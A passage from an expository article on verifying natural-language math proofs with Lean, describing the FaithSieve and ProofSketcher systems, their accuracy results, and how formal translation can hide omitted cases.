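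5. If the move looked sound, FaithSieve tries to prove the statement in Lean. If the move looked wrong, it tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. It counts a failed attempt as inconclusive, since proof search can fail for many reasons.
6. It reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model weighs all the evidence and either accepts the proof or names a risky step.

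(Obligations that are pure arithmetic, such as 1² + 2² = 7, go to a calculator instead of Lean. The calculator doesn't try values for a variable, so it can't do the kind of search that finds x = 2 in the power equation.)

The third step could expose a missing case even when the final claim is true. In the proof about n³ − n, the obligation for the case split would be that every integer has the form 3k or 3k + 1, and Lean can prove the negation using n = 2. The check depends on the model recording the move as a case split. The published rules for choosing the type are based on the words "case" and "split", but an author can write "if n = 3k" and use neither.

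FaithSieve uses Lean's result only if the translation passes the faithfulness check in the fourth step. The score is

$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{prem}}\,S_{\text{conc}}}\;S_{\text{hol}},$$

where all the quantities lie between 0 and 1. To calculate S_prem, a language model lists the assumptions in the original obligation, scores how well the Lean statement preserves each one, and takes the average. S_conc is the same for the conclusion. S_hol is the average of five general judgments, for example whether the implication runs in the right direction. A translation also has to pass separately on a few critical points, including the conclusion and the direction.

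The formula can miss an omission if the translator adds the missing assumption. Suppose the written step goes from x² = 3x to x = 3, and the Lean version states that if x ≠ 0 and x² = 3x, then x = 3. The Lean version keeps the original premise and conclusion, so S_prem and S_conc could both be 1. The formula penalizes the extra assumption only if the model lowers one of the scores because of it. If the model lowered one of the five general judgments to 0.5 and left everything else at 1, the total would still be 0.9.

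Wang and colleagues had two experts review 135 translations without seeing FaithSieve's decisions. FaithSieve had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful translations and 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones, so about one in nine accepted translations was unfaithful. Of the 13 unfaithful translations it accepted, five had added or strengthened assumptions, six were vacuous or trivial, and five had a weakened conclusion (some had more than one problem).

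Even so, the check helped a lot. The table gives exact first-error accuracy, the share of proofs for which the system named the right first error or correctly found none, on the 350 olympiad-level proofs:

| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment of the whole proof | 72.29% | 53.71% |
| Moves reviewed one at a time, without Lean | 73.43% | 71.14% |
| Full system with the faithfulness check loosened | 70.86% | 70.86% |
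| Full system without splitting steps into moves | 60.86% | 62.29% |
| Full system | 81.43% | 74.00% |

On the 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for direct judgment. Reviewing single moves barely improved on direct judgment, and adding Lean raised accuracy by another eight points. But with a loosened check, the system did slightly worse than the same model without Lean, and proofs of the wrong statement seem to have misled it. The smaller model gained most from reviewing single moves and much less from Lean.

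Wang and colleagues don't report results by type of obligation, so we can't tell how often the check on case splits found an uncovered case. Two of their six worked examples show errors that the system caught, and both are errors of commission. In one, the solver claims that X² + 7 equals (X² + 2)² + 1 + 1 + 1. At X = 1 the left side is 8 and the right side is 12, and Lean proved that the identity is false.

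The other example shows how little a formal result can cover. The solver concluded from two equations, 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, that a = 4/3, and Lean proved that this is wrong. The paper then gives the correct value as 4/5, but the equations give 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. Lean had checked only that a isn't 4/3, not the value the paper offered in its place.

The system's coverage of mathematics is also limited, since its olympiad set contains only algebra and number theory. Wang and colleagues expect geometry and combinatorics to be harder to translate because these fields involve diagrams, constructions and ways of counting. The 2025 olympiad problem about tiles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a case, is a combinatorics problem.

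### ProofSketcher

In *ProofSketcher*, a language model writes a plan for a proof in a small formal language, and a checker determines which proof obligations the plan creates. The plan labels each step as a rewrite, a case split, an induction or a contradiction, and marks anything unproved as a hole.

The checker adds an obligation for the case where a condition fails, so the model cannot leave that case out. FaithSieve instead takes its list of cases from the text and then has to check whether the list is complete.

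The checker either proves each obligation with its own rules or sends it to an outside solver, which must return a certificate that a separate trusted program can verify. If an obligation fails, the model gets a report identifying the step and the cause, such as an unsatisfied precondition, and rewrites only that step. For example, dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 should produce such a report. The proof is complete only when no holes are left.

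The published results measure how often the system proves theorems. On miniF2F, a benchmark of formal olympiad-level problems, it proved 92.21%, compared with 88.93% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On ProofNet, the respective figures were 44.62% and 37.10%. These results don't measure how well the system would judge a solution someone else wrote. A critic built this way would first have to turn the solution into a plan, and the rule for case splits applies only to splits that appear in the plan. The paper warns that obligations must keep their meaning when translated for outside solvers, and that this translation is a common source of subtle errors.

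### When the translation hides the omission

In each of these examples, Lean accepts the formal version although the written solution has a gap:

| Written solution | Formal version | What Lean confirms |
|---|---|---|
| n³ − n, with n = 3k + 2 missing | one theorem about 3k and another about 3k + 1 | both theorems, but nothing about every integer |
| x² = 3x, so x = 3 | if x ≠ 0 and x² = 3x, then x = 3 | a true statement that leaves out x = 0 |
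| The power equation, answered with 1, 4 and 5 | if x is 1, 4 or 5, then the power is 1 | that the listed values work |
| n³ − n, with n = 3k + 2 missing | for every integer n, 3 divides n³ − n | the whole claim, by a proof that treats all three remainders |

In the first three rows, the formal statement is weaker than what the solver needed, which a reader can see by comparing it carefully with the problem. The last row is more troublesome because the formal statement is correct and Lean has a complete proof of it, but that proof isn't the author's. A language model translating a written proof can add the missing remainder as easily as a mathematician fills a gap while reading. Wang and colleagues describe the same danger within a proof. If the author goes from a to b and from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step was valid. A stronger automatic prover makes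 this worse because it can complete the proof using less of the author's argument.

Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that benchmarks for grading ordinary-language proofs measure the wrong thing. Lean can check a formal proof reliably and at no cost, so a judge only has to decide whether the formal statement is the one we meant. This is a strong argument if we want to know whether a theorem is true. It isn't enough if we want to know whether a student's proof is complete, or if we use a critic's verdict to train a model to write complete proofs. The formal statement about n³ − n can be faithful and have a valid proof while the student's solution covers only two thirds of the integers.

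Miranda's emphasis on the statement is still useful to a reviewer. A simple check is to list every assumption in the formal version and look for each one in the problem or in an earlier line of the solution. If the translator added x ≠ 0 to make the proof work, and the solution never establishes it, the reviewer has found the omission. FaithSieve produces something close to this list when it checks a translation, because it records missing assumptions and suggests revisions. Developers who keep only Lean's final result lose the records most likely to show what the solver left out.

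To avoid the problem in the last row, the formal version has to keep the author's cases as written. The translator should state "every n has the form 3k or 3k + 1" as a separate claim and check it in Lean before attempting the final theorem. Lean will reject it, which is informative only because the claim came from the solution. For the power equation, the corresponding claim is that a power equals 1 only if the base is 1 or the exponent is 0. The solver never wrote "only", so the translator has to add that word to expose the error, and the faithfulness check may count it as a change to the text.
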